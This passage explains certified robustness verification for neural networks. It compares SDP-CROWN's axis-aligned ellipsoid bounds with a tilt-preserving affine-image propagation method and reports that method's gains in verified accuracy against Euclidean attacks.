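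The ellipsoids in *SDP-CROWN* are axis-aligned, which suits this example because its weights map a ball to a ball. Weights usually map a ball to a tilted ellipsoid, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid that encloses it can add a lot of empty space. For the sums $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 0.9x_2$, scaled to the same range, the axis-aligned ellipse is about 38 times too wide in the tilted ellipse's narrowest direction. Chiu and colleagues report that the method works well on networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants but can degrade badly on others. The method applies to one hidden layer, but its advantage is for Euclidean balls, not for the input box.

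Affine-image propagation (November 2026) keeps the tilt of the set of hidden sums by describing it as the image of the previous layer's set under the weights. This description is exact for the first hidden layer, so it introduces no error in a one-hidden-layer network. In deeper networks, errors enter at later layers, which start from an approximate set. The method also adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to the smaller set, whereas *SDP-CROWN* takes them from the box.

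With tilted sets, the program again has a large semidefinite constraint, so Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition that takes less computation to check. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Chiu and colleagues use a rescaled version of this test and choose the scaling together with the bound. Some positive semidefinite matrices fail the test, so the bounds can be looser than those of the full program, but they remain valid.

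Affine-image propagation improved verified accuracy over the best earlier methods by 17% to 57.5% on five networks for digits and small color photographs, none of them trained to have small Lipschitz constants. Splitting the problem into cases increased the gains to between 27% and 63.5%. These results are again for Euclidean attacks. An appendix extends the method to other distances, including the one that defines the input box, but the gains for boxes may be smaller because the older propagation methods already work very well there.
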